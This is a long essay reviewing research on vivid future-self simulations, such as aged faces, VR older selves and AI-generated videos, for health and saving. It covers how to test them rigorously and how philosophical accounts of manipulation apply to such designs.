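### Damaged and healthy futures

Smoking is a better subject for a frightening simulation, because quitting works and the person who quits benefits. In *Internet-Based Photoaging Within Australian Pharmacies to Promote Smoking Cessation*, Burford, Jiwa and colleagues (2013) recruited 160 smokers aged 18 to 30 in pharmacies around Perth. All received standard advice on quitting. Half also saw images of their own faces aged by software, both as lifelong smokers and as non-smokers.

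Six months later, 22 of the 80 people who had seen the pictures said they had quit smoking, compared with 5 of the other 80. A breath test for carbon monoxide confirmed that 11 people in the first group (14%) and 1 in the second (1%) had quit. This is one of the best results for any vivid simulation, since quitting is hard and the confirmed figures don't rely on people's own reports. Such reports can be unreliable, as the test failed to confirm more than half of the claims.

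However, the result is based on only 12 confirmed quitters, and a breath test detects only recent smoking. The control group saw no pictures, so the extra attention given to the smokers who did may have helped them quit. Those smokers also saw the damage alongside the healthier alternative and had a pharmacist to advise them, the combination of threat and efficacy that Witte's model recommends.

*Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* used a similar contrast with 21 adults in Indianapolis who were recovering from addiction. In virtual reality, they met two versions of themselves 15 years older, one who still used drugs or alcohol and showed the effects, and one who was healthy and had stayed in recovery. The designers wrote each older self's speech from what the participant had said about the harm of using and their hopes for the future,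 so one might describe a drunk-driving accident and the other buying a home. The session took less than six minutes. For the next 30 days, participants received a daily picture of the healthy self on their phones.

Immediately after the session, participants felt more similar and connected to their future selves, and craved drugs less. They also became more patient. The delay at which a reward lost half its value rose from 86 days to 171. About a month later, they still felt more similar to their future selves, but the gain in patience had disappeared and the drop in craving had faded.

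Eighteen of the 21 participants were still abstinent at the follow-up, whereas most patients in this field relapse within six months. However, the study had no control group. Participants had already been abstinent for 74 days on average and were attending about 24 appointments or meetings a month, so many of them might have stayed abstinent anyway.

The researchers point out that none of the three participants who relapsed had felt more similar to their future selves after the session. Three people are too few to support a conclusion. Someone already close to relapse might also find it harder to believe in a healthy older self, so the lack of response could be a sign of the risk rather than a cause of it.

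*Personalized Virtual Reality Future Selves Elicit Introspective Brain Activation* (Oberlin, Dzemidzic and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same project, reports brain scans of 20 of the 21 participants, taken within about an hour of the session. Videos of the older selves activated regions involved in self-reflection and imagining the future more than a video of an empty park did. The damaged and healthy selves produced very similar activity. The participants were probably thinking about themselves, but the scans don't show whether the simulation helps people stay off drugs. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, also list an affiliation with a company, Relate XR.

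The paper explains that participants always met the damaged self first and the healthy one last, so that they would leave with the hopeful version in mind. This was meant to reduce the psychological danger of meeting the damaged self. The precaution was useful, but the fixed order also means that nobody can tell which of the two had the effect, or whether one would have been enough.

The test that the pilot lacked is now under way in a randomised trial, which Indiana University's registry entry, *Enhancing Prospective Thinking in Early Recovery*, lists as still enrolling. People in the control group visit the same virtual park without meeting anyone, and receive daily pictures of a stranger instead of their healthy older self. The researchers will test for drugs and alcohol after 30 days and after six months. The trial should show whether the older selves add anything to a pleasant session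 in a headset, but not whether the damaged self is necessary, because everyone in the treatment group will meet both the damaged and the healthy one.

Some evidence suggests that showing harm alone isn't enough. *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine* describes a trial in which 61 men in treatment either watched virtual reality scenes of drug use followed by arrest or illness, or were put on a waiting list. The scenes reduced craving more than waiting did, but the men's intention to use methamphetamine fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. *Virtual Reality in Prevention and Treatment of Substance‐Related Disorders* (Glavak‐Tkalić, Šimunović and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised evidence on virtual reality for substance use as limited.

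### Watching oneself succeed

Self-modelling is meant to give people the confidence that a frightening picture can't. Fox and Bailenson (2009), in *Virtual Self-Modeling*, had people wear a headset and watch a virtual figure with their own face. In one experiment, the figure grew thinner while they exercised and fatter while they stood still. They chose to do more exercise than people whose figure never changed. In another, people who watched their own figure run on a treadmill reported more exercise over the next 24 hours than people who watched a stranger's figure run or their own figure stand around.

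The shrinking figure also addresses delay discounting. Real exercise takes weeks to change someone's body, but the figure changed within minutes, so people saw the reward while they were still exercising. We can't tell from a day of self-reported exercise, though, whether the effect lasts once people learn that their real bodies respond far more slowly.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with AI-generated video and audio in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*. For the video, they filmed six fit people doing two exercises with good form. Each user picked their preferred body type, and software swapped the user's face onto it to make a 30-to-40-second clip. For the audio, a language model wrote encouragement based on the user's answers to a daily questionnaire, and a clone of the user's voice read it out.

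The first experiment lasted a week and had 28 participants. Nine watched the video each day, ten heard the audio, and nine got neutral instructions. The researchers assigned people to groups by physical condition, apparently not at random. Every day, participants held a wall-sit (sitting with the back against a wall and no chair) for as long as they could, then did as many crunches as they could. The researchers measured improvement as a percentage of each person's first-day result, so going from 20 crunches to 30 counts as 50%.

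By the end of the week, the video group had improved at crunches by 62 percentage points more than the control group (one-tailed p = 0.004). It had also improved at wall-sits by 31 points more, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The audio had no reliable effect on either exercise. Several participants thought the cloned voice sounded funny or distracting, and one said he stopped thinking about it once the exercise began.

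The second experiment dropped the audio and lasted four weeks. Eighteen people continued from the first experiment and 13 joined, which gave 16 in the video group and 15 in the control group. In the final week, the video group was ahead by 31 percentage points on wall-sits (one-tailed p = 0.007) and 28 on crunches (p < 0.001).

The video group gained most of that lead early, when it was improving faster than the control group. The difference in their rates of improvement shrank over the second and third weeks, and in the last week the two groups improved at about the same rate. The video group's enjoyment also peaked early, after five to seven days, then fell back towards the control group's level. He and colleagues attribute this to habituation, the tendency to respond less to something after repeated exposure. One participant lost interest because the videos were so repetitive. Another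 had roughly doubled his crunches but still felt that the standard in the video was out of reach.

Confidence held up better. The video group's belief in its ability to exercise tended to rise compared with the control group's, though it dipped slightly in the last week. He and colleagues suggest that by then people had adopted the figure in the video as their own standard and no longer needed the prompt. That would explain why the video group kept its lead, but the strength they had built in the first two weeks would also explain it.

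A more basic problem with the experiments is that the control group didn't watch a daily video, so a clip of a stranger with good form might have worked just as well. The obvious comparison is the same clip with the original face left in.

The video also didn't keep people exercising. Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end of the four weeks, and people dropped out at about the same rate whether they watched it or not. The researchers paid participants for each full week they completed. They measured how hard people tried on days when they exercised, which matters less for the many people who struggle to start at all.

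### Choosing what to show

Before choosing what to show, a designer can ask the user whether she thinks the recommended action would work and whether she thinks she could do it. If she answers yes to both but keeps putting it off, a picture of the harm may help, particularly when she needs to act only once, as with a vaccination. The picture should show harm to her and be only moderately frightening. She should see the healthier alternative last, next to a button that books the appointment.

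If the user believes in the action but doubts she can do it, or has to keep it up for months, the designer should show her succeeding. Her on-screen version should be slightly better than she is now and should improve as she does. Even then, the designer should expect the benefit to slow after about two weeks and have something else ready, such as a plan for days when she doesn't feel like doing it.

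Sometimes a designer should show neither consequences nor successful performance. Showing the consequences of smoking to a smoker who wants treatment and can't get it will only frighten him more, and showing him succeeding would be a false promise. Schools also shouldn't lend out simulated babies to prevent pregnancy, because the only randomised trial suggests that the babies make pregnancy more likely.

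This advice combines results from separate experiments. None of them tested showing each person either harm or success depending on what that person believed, so a designer who follows the advice should still test the result. The advice also applies only to users who already have the goal, which excludes the student torn between teaching and medicine.

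## Testing whether behaviour changed

Most of the trials behind this advice could have produced a result in favour of simulation, but few were large enough to show that it doesn't work. With 20 or 30 people in each group, a researcher can always attribute a disappointing result to chance.

A trial can count against a simulation only if its designers decide in advance the smallest benefit that would make the simulation worth using. Suppose a pension provider sets this at one extra saver per 200 customers. If the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from no extra savers to one per 500 customers, the provider can drop the simulation. If it runs from none to one per 50, the trial was too small to show whether the simulation is worth using.

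### From feelings to records

The provider could measure whether a customer feels closer to her older self, intends to save more, or says she has saved more, or whether her account shows a deposit. Only the last of these measures the behaviour directly. Researchers often stop at feelings and intentions because they can measure both in one sitting.

In *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting*, Epstein, Paluch and colleagues (2022) enrolled adults with prediabetes in a weight-loss programme and randomised 64 of them in the seventh week. One group described seven events they were looking forward to, from one month to ten years away, and an app prompted them to picture these events up to three times a day. The control group got prompts on the same schedule, but saw a blank page and answered questions about recent decisions.

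After six months, the people who had pictured their futures had become more patient than the control group in hypothetical choices about money, even when nobody reminded them of the events they had pictured. But the groups didn't differ in weight, long-term blood sugar or physical activity (measured with a motion sensor), so measuring only the money choices would have made the method look successful.

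Epstein and colleagues suggest that the programme left little room for improvement, since participants lost almost 10 kg on average. The trial was also too small to detect a benefit much smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. However, *Episodic Future Thinking in a Fully Remote, Multi-Component Behavioral Intervention* reports the same pattern over 24 weeks in 90 people with type 2 diabetes, whose discounting fell relative to a control group with no overall effect on blood sugar or weight. A fall in discounting is therefore weak evidence that a simulation worked, though it can help to explain why one did.

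Records can mislead too. If a customer replaces a regular deposit with a one-time deposit, the count of one-time deposits rises even though she saves no more. The provider should count every kind of saving and check some months later whether the money is still there.

### Imagination as the comparison group

Episodic future thinking is a cheap alternative that is also hard to outperform. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2022) pooled 174 effects from 48 articles with 3,882 participants. In each experiment, people imagined future events before choosing between something now and something better later. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% interval 0.33 to 0.55). It was similar for choices about money (0.46) and for health choices such as those about food, alcohol and smoking (0.39).

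The effect depended on what people imagined. Positive events had an average effect of 0.52, while neutral ones had an average effect of 0.18, which could be due to chance. The few studies of negative events had an average effect of −0.18, which could also be due to chance. *Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) reviews four experiments on negative events, which made people more patient in two and less patient in the other two. A trial that compares a frightening simulation with pleasant imagination therefore couldn't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the mood.

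Vividness also seemed to help. Across studies, each extra standard deviation of vividness was associated with an effect 0.18 larger. This estimate comes from the 31% of articles that reported vividness for both groups, and it compares studies rather than individuals, so some other feature of those studies may explain it. If vividness is the cause, and a headset makes the future one standard deviation more vivid than imagination does, the headset's effect would be about 0.18 larger than imagination's. A trial would need roughly 485 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while the experiment that compared virtual reality with two chairs had about 30.

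The evidence is thinner outside the laboratory. Brown and Stein describe a study in which overweight women ate fewer calories at dinner in a food court while listening to recordings of their imagined futures. In another study, a week of daily practice changed neither discounting nor how much people ate. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) found no significant change in how people valued years of life further in the future. In the meta-analysis, the effect on health choices was 0.57 in groups prone to impulsive choices, such as people with obesity or addictions, but only 0.13 in everyone else, which could be due to chance. Rösch and colleagues warn that merely fantasising about a good future can make people less likely to work for it.

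The choice of comparison group determines what the provider can learn:

| The comparison group gets | A difference would show that |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Something in the package works, perhaps only the attention |
| The provider's usual reminder | The simulation beats current practice |
| Guided imagination of the same future | The technology adds something |
| The same device with a stranger's aged face | The user's own face matters |
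| The same content in plain writing | The vivid portrayal matters |

If the provider can run only two comparison groups, it should choose the usual reminder and guided imagination. It can use the first to decide whether to change what it does now, and the second to decide whether to buy headsets or print a worksheet.

The imagination group needs proper instructions, which the control group in the life-choice study didn't get. Epstein and colleagues had participants write three or four sentences in the present tense about where they were, who was with them, what they were doing and how they felt. Staff phoned anyone whose description lacked detail. In a pension trial, the imagined event should involve the savings, because in the meta-analysis imagining something tied to the choice had an effect of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for any future event.

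The imagination group should also get the same time, reminders and help with planning as the simulation group. The groups' expectations of benefit are harder to match. In many experiments on future thinking, the control group recalls recent events, but Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, point out that recalling the past can lead people to think about the future. They had a control group play mobile games and then describe the games in detail. Patients would hardly expect that to improve their health, so Rung and Epstein (2020), in *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, had people write about health information instead. Imagining the future still made people more patient than either kind of control task did.

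Brown and Stein note that Rung and Epstein didn't measure whether the groups expected the same benefit. The problem is probably worse for a headset, which looks much more like a treatment than a writing exercise does. Researchers can at least ask people in every group how much they expect to benefit, after the instructions and before measuring anything else.

### Concealing the purpose

Researchers can hide what they plan to measure, even when participants can see that their face has been aged. Hershfield and colleagues did this by pretending that the questions about money came from another team. Brown and Stein describe an experiment in which students who wanted to lose weight saw either a slimmer or a current version of themselves in a virtual fitting room. Those who saw the slimmer version ate less ice cream in a taste test, whose purpose is harder to guess than that of a question about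 dieting. The people taking measurements shouldn't know who is in which group either, a precaution Epstein and colleagues took.

Studies disagree about how much demand effects matter. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from experiments that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, although the effect varied between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people and found that telling them the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but had no detectable effect on what they did or what else they thought.

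Demand effects probably don't explain most of the benefit of future thinking. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose, and the average effect was smaller where guessing was easiest (0.38) than where it was hardest (0.53). But a demand effect of 0.21 would be larger than the 0.18 that a more vivid headset might add, so researchers testing for that gain need to account for it. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) warn that researchers often leave demand effects uncontrolled in studies involving computers, partly because they assume computerised procedures are immune.

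The usual sign of a demand effect is a change in people's answers without a matching change in records of their behaviour. Another is a larger effect among participants who guessed the study's purpose, which researchers can check by asking participants at the end what they thought it was. This check isn't conclusive, because people who benefited may also find the purpose easier to guess.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

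A preregistered plan should name the main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical test. Without such a plan, researchers can try several outcomes and report the best. If a simulation does nothing and a team tests ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one has p < 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

In the trial of aged selfies in Mexico, only one of three measures of participation improved, and Robalino and colleagues added that measure after preregistration. A test on the published counts for it gives p = 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.017 (0.05 / 3) under a strict correction for three outcomes. That correction is somewhat harsh because the outcomes overlap, but the finding is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

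A study's registration needs to specify how the outcome will be calculated, because different calculations can give different results. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, tested whether recalling personal memories makes people more patient. In their first experiment, recall increased patience when they measured the area under each person's discounting curve, but not when they used the hyperbolic formula that gives k. They reported both results. A team could have claimed either result by reporting only one measure, and readers wouldn't have known unless the registration named the measure. Readers can check for this by comparing a paper's main outcome measure with the registered one.

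### Following everyone for long enough

How long to follow people depends on the behaviour. If people set a pension contribution once, the provider needs to check a year later whether they have kept it. Exercise needs to be measured repeatedly over months, including after the simulation has stopped.

Short trials are vulnerable to novelty effects, in which people respond to something because it's unusual. The early lead typically shrinks while the system is still running, often as people stop opening it. In the remote diabetes trial, use of the future-thinking exercises declined over the 24 weeks. The Mexican trial lasted a month, so it can't show whether the invitations would have kept working. A comparison group that received equally odd messages without an aged face would help separate the effect of novelty from that of the face.

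Researchers should also analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the simulation, because people who choose to use something differ from people who don't. In the prediabetes trial, participants who opened the app more often lost more weight. Yet the future-thinking group opened it an average of 218 times, against 137 for the control group, and lost no more weight. Keener participants probably did more of everything, including opening the app. In Mexico, the clients who followed the invitation through to a contribution tended to be older and to have larger balances, so researchers who compared them with the whole control group would attribute existing differences to the aged face.

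Comparisons of amounts of money can involve the same mistake. Robalino and colleagues report that, among people who made a one-time contribution, the control group gave an average of 3,063 pesos and the invited group gave 1,327 pesos more, an increase of 43%. That estimate comes from a regression. Dividing the published totals by the number of contributors gives a difference of about 1,005 pesos, or 33%. Both figures cover only people who contributed, and the invitation may have changed who contributed. Across everyone assigned, the invited group's total was 54% higher, but the difference was only 24 pesos per client, or a little over a dollar.

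### How many people a trial needs

The Mexican counts also show how large a trial has to be. In the control group, 355 of 24,426 clients made a one-time contribution (1.45%), compared with 412 of 24,427 in the invited group (1.69%). The 16% increase is a difference of 0.23 percentage points, or one extra contributor for roughly every 430 people invited. Its standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 0.11 points

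where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.45 points, so the invitation might produce one extra contributor per 220 people or one per 7,800.

Power is the chance that a trial will reach p < 0.05 if the effect is real. If the true difference is exactly what the researchers observed, the power is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.233/0.1125 − 1.96 = 0.11, which is about 54%. A trial of nearly 49,000 people thus had little better than an even chance of detecting the effect. The number needed in each group for 80% power is

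n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 44,500

or 89,000 people in all. Even that may be too few, because a result that only just reaches significance has often had luck on its side, and the true difference may be smaller.

A study of 50 people is far too small to detect such an effect. With 25 in each group and the Mexican rates, there's a 45% chance that nobody in either group contributes. In a study of 200, we would expect one or two contributors per group. Studies of this size can only detect large effects on common behaviours. If half of people would act without the simulation, it has to raise that share to about 69% for a study of 200 to have 80% power, and to about 85% for a study of 50.

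Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 25 people per group, a difference in averages has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction overstates it more than fivefold. A team with only 200 users should pick a behaviour that users perform often, measure it repeatedly, and treat the study as a check that people can and will use the system.

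### Why published averages run high

If researchers published every study, the ones that underestimated the effect by chance would balance these exaggerations. Publication bias arises when significant results are more likely to be published, so that a meta-analysis averages mostly studies that overestimated the effect.

Rösch and colleagues looked for unpublished studies by searching thesis databases and writing to 25 researchers, which produced two more. Of the effects they analysed, 16% were unpublished. These averaged 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the published effects. Taken alone, the unpublished effects could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two averages.

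They also checked whether small studies with poor results were missing. The results of small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. One test found a lopsided pattern, which suggests that some studies are missing, but another did not. Filling the apparent gaps with 13 imaginary studies lowered the average to 0.30, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.43, while a different correction left it at 0.43. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that checking for lopsidedness assumes sample size is unrelated to effect size, and that asking whether there is any bias is pointless because there always is some.

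The benefit of future thinking remained after every correction, but the largest sample in the meta-analysis had 200 people, and Rösch and colleagues knew of no large preregistered replication. It seems safer to plan for an effect of about 0.3, rather than 0.44, on choices made soon after imagining the future.

Other averages have shrunk much further. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to make people's behaviour greener without paying them, such as through information, appeals or comparisons with others. The uncorrected average improvement was 0.09 standard deviations, but it was 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group, 0.14 in those with 100 to 500, and 0.03 in larger ones.

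Their correction averages many statistical models of publication bias. The model that dominated the result, known as the precision-effect test, fits a line through the studies:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so b₀ estimates the effect in a study of unlimited size. After correction, the average effect was zero, and the data were 63.5 times as probable under a true average of zero as under a nonzero one.

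That conclusion depends on the models that relate effects to standard errors. When Hardaker and colleagues left them out, the evidence no longer favoured either an effect or no effect. Small studies may also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as more intensive help for each participant. And since results still varied slightly between studies after correction, some of the interventions may work. The reanalysis is strong evidence that the original average is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the true average is exactly zero.

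These interventions were mostly not vivid simulations, so the zero can't be applied to vivid simulation. But aged faces similarly had a far smaller effect among the pension clients than in the small laboratory groups. A provider planning its own trial should base its sample size on the pension clients' result, even though using the laboratory results would make the trial much cheaper.

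## Telling help from manipulation

A trial can show that a simulation made people save more, but a lie could produce the same result. If a bank falsely told its customers that the state pension was about to end, many of them would probably save more. To tell whether a simulation helps people or manipulates them, a designer has to look at how it changes their minds, as well as whether it does.

Manipulation is influence that is wrong, at least to some degree, because of how it works on a person. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to convince Tonya with reasons to do what he wants. He might now exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, or dwell on something in her own plan that frightens her. We could reasonably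 call each of these manipulation, but it's hard to find one thing they have in common.

### Four accounts

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Its clearest example comes from a leaked Facebook document, reportedly about how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt useless or like failures. Facebook called the report misleading. If an advertiser did this, most of the teenagers wouldn't know why they were seeing the advertisement at that moment, so they couldn't allow for its influence.

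Someone talking to a simulation of her 60-year-old self knows that she is doing so, but an influence can also be hidden because it defeats assumptions that people usually rely on. A smoker who sees diseased lungs on a cigarette packet can work out that a health authority wants to put him off smoking. Susser and colleagues think he would rightly feel manipulated if he later learned that alcohol companies had paid officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, even though the pictures were the same.

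Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this account because the person being pressured usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that if she can't resist, she has been coerced, and if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason. This overlooks the common case in which she can resist a guilt trip but finds it hard. Someone who relies on that difficulty isn't offering her a reason.

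In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) objects to influence that doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked as people imagine. He also mentions sellers who use vivid descriptions to make winning the lottery appealing or going without life insurance unappealing, when a more neutral description would leave people freer to weigh the choice. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery and jokingly demonstrates it by telling the interviewer that he had worked on his book for 15 years and would be so sad if people didn't like it that he didn't know how he'd cope.

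How this definition applies depends largely on the word "sufficiently". Susser and colleagues point out that police who trick a kidnapper seem to have engaged his reflection as much as they ought to, so by this definition they wouldn't be manipulating him. Sunstein had already said in a footnote that the word concerns only how much reflection takes place, not whether the influence is justified. His clarification answers the kidnapper objection, but a designer still can't work out from it how much reflection is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people influence each other without argument all the time, for example by dressing up for a date, and few would call that manipulation.

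A manipulator can also encourage reflection. Someone who spends ten minutes asking a simulated older self good questions is deliberating, even if the designer has made sure that every answer favours medicine. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) questions the view that manipulators bypass or subvert reason, which it describes as dominant. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulators use a person's reasoning for their own ends.

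In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things only as much as those things matter. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he considers ideal. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, using hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince him that his wife is unfaithful, then intensifying his jealousy.

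On this account, the same technique can be help or manipulation. Noggle doesn't consider it manipulation when a speaker describes starving children vividly so that listeners give the children's suffering its proper weight. In his example of manipulation, Jack and his partner, Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she gives in more easily when she's anxious. The danger to her job is real but irrelevant to the decision.

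On Noggle's account, an advertiser who truly believes his absurd claims isn't manipulating anyone, because the ideal comes from the advertiser's own view. Noggle accepts this and says we can criticise such a person for other faults. But a user given false hope is in the same position whether or not the designer shared it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from Michael Klenk, who thinks people manipulate when they don't care whether their methods reveal real reasons to the other person. This suits AI systems better, because nobody chooses each sentence a language model produces, and a program that keeps whatever increases sales could end up using guilt without anyone intending it.

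A fourth group of philosophers focus on pressure. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes it clear that he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor need not have hidden anything or said anything false. But manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Iago can mislead Othello without putting any on him. Most of these philosophers therefore treat pressure as one form of manipulation among others.

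In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain tricks and pressure in the same way, by arguing that both induce mistakes. He thinks pressure works when it gets people to act against their better judgement. But the patient may not be making a mistake, since he values staying on good terms with his doctor.

### When an emotion fits

Most vivid simulations are meant to stir emotion, so a designer needs to know when that is acceptable. One view is that vividness corrects people's known tendency to feel little about outcomes decades away, however much those outcomes matter. Sunstein gives this view some support in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, where he says that people whose future self feels like a stranger are open to manipulation that harms that stranger. Lenders who offer easy credit already benefit from this, and seeing an aged image of their own face might help borrowers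 resist. The opposing view is that a vivid picture gives one outcome more weight than its probability justifies, as in Sunstein's lottery example.

Suppose an insurer offers the student a policy to cover her for the next ten years. There is a 2% chance that illness will stop her teaching and cost her $100,000. The average loss is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000, so a policy costing $1,500 would be good value and one costing $6,000 would probably be poor value. Let w be the weight she gives the illness when she decides, expressed as a probability. She buys if

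w × $100,000 > price

If she has never seriously thought about illness, w may be close to zero, and she turns down the policy even at $1,500. The insurer then shows her an older self who is too ill to climb the stairs to her classroom. If this raises w to 2%, the simulation has corrected her neglect, and she buys the policy at $1,500 but would refuse it at $6,000. If it raises w to 10%, she also buys at $1,500, but she would have paid up to $10,000. The insurer can't tell which has happened from her purchase at $1,500.

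She could sensibly give the risk a weight somewhat above 2%, and pay more than $2,000 to avoid it, because losing $100,000 might mean losing her home. But increasing fear doesn't always correct a person's judgment. Another customer who already lies awake worrying about illness may give the risk a weight of 10% before seeing the scene, which would then push her further from a sensible weight. A designer who claims to be correcting neglect therefore has to find out whether the particular user neglects the risk.

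Now suppose the insurer also shows her a scene in which she stays well, the outcome with a 98% chance. If each scene lasts two minutes, the illness takes up half of her viewing time despite having only a 2% chance, and she may even think the two outcomes are equally likely. A grid of 100 small figures, two of them ill, would give her a better idea of the odds.

Matching the viewing time to the odds would give the illness too little weight. Noggle wants emotions to track relevance, and an unlikely disaster can matter more to a decision than a likely ordinary day. The healthy future matters here mainly because she will have paid for a policy she never used. A fair simulation would state the 2% chance, show both futures briefly, and include the price of the policy in each. Even then, her fear might be disproportionate, because she could repeat the correct figure and still feel that the illness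 is coming.

The kind of emotion matters as well as its strength. In an example from Noggle, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry about it when he has reason only to be disappointed. An insurer could similarly make the student ashamed of being uninsured when the facts justify only some worry.

The objection about probability is much weaker for a plain picture of the student's face at 70. She will probably live to be old, so the picture doesn't dramatise a remote possibility. If the designer adds poverty or loneliness, he needs to know how likely they are.

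### Four designs

There are four designs to judge. In the first, which Hershfield and colleagues tested, an aged face on a savings page grows sadder as the user saves less. In the second, an AI-generated older self argues for one career. In the third, the older self recounts invented memories in the first person. In the fourth, a bank sends a customer an unrequested message signed "your future self".

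The philosophers didn't write about these designs, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. Each verdict is for a user who knows that a computer made the simulation, but not what instructions it followed.

| Design | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face that grows sadder | No, she can see it respond | Borderline, because the page also shows her the figures | Yes, if the designer knows the sadness is exaggerated | Yes, mild |
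| Older self who advocates one career | Yes, she doesn't know what the designer left out | Borderline, because she has time to think but hears one side | Yes, if the designer knows that the omissions matter | Only if it seems disappointed when she disagrees |
| Invented memories | Partly, she may not know which details have any basis | Borderline, because a memory invites trust | Yes, if the designer means them to pass as evidence | No |
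| Bank's message | Yes, if it disguises the sale | Yes, if it prompts her to buy at once | Yes, unless the bank believes the message | Yes, if it repeats or is hard to stop |

The accounts differ most on the sad face. Susser and colleagues' view implies that it is no more manipulative than an open guilt trip, because nothing is hidden and a user who moves the slider back and forth will soon see how it works. But the face works much like Sunstein's joke about his book, by making the user responsible for somebody's sadness. The pressure account better explains what is wrong with that, because a user who prefers to save less has to make her own older face look sad.

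The sad expression is also inaccurate. It follows the slider, and a designer can hardly believe that each extra percentage point of salary makes a pensioner look happier. Since a neutral face seemed to work about as well, a designer would probably lose little by dropping the expressions.

The older self who advocates a career fits the hidden-influence account better. People who ask someone how a career turned out assume that the answer could be "badly", but here the designer has ruled that answer out. Telling the user that the conversation is simulated doesn't correct this assumption, because she could still think the system had predicted how her life would probably go. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also worry that influence through a person's own face, voice and values is especially hard to detect or resist.

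Their experiment did not settle whether one-sided conversations change people's choices, but a designer can judge whether a conversation is manipulative without knowing that. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. If a designer writes an advocate who can report only success, and the user doesn't know this, that is a manipulative practice even if she ignores him and becomes an engineer.

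The accounts also differ on whether the designer manipulates her if he honestly believes that medicine is the best career for her and that its risks are too small to mention. On Noggle's 1996 account he doesn't, but on Klenk's he does if he never bothered to check. Klenk's view gives better guidance, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by staying ignorant.

Inventing a memory isn't wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that playing on an audience's emotions in drama seems perfectly acceptable, and a user can enjoy a scene from her future in the same spirit. The problem starts when she treats the scene as testimony. "I remember the day my worst pupil passed" invites the trust people give to a witness, although nobody witnessed the event. If she would find the same event much less persuasive when worded as "a teacher might see a struggling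 pupil pass", some of the first-person version's power comes from that misplaced trust.

The bank's message can count as wrong under all four accounts, for different reasons. If the bank signs the message and states its fee, the message is no longer hidden, but it may still frighten or pester the customer. Timing can make it worse. Susser and colleagues judge that Uber wasn't manipulating drivers when it sent notices urging them to reach arbitrary earnings targets, because the drivers could see what the company was doing. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the targets to a driver's bills. A bank would be doing something similar if it sent its message just after a customer had overdrawn her account, without telling her why it came then.

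### Working criteria

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some doubt that there is one, but designers can't wait for them to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature people are objecting to and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The four accounts and the four designs suggest six things to check.

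The requirement that content be accurate comes from Noggle's standard for beliefs. An invented scene can meet this standard if the conclusions the user draws from it are true. The scene of the struggling pupil who passes biology, for example, is misleading if such pupils rarely pass. Omissions can also mislead, as in Noggle's example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries.

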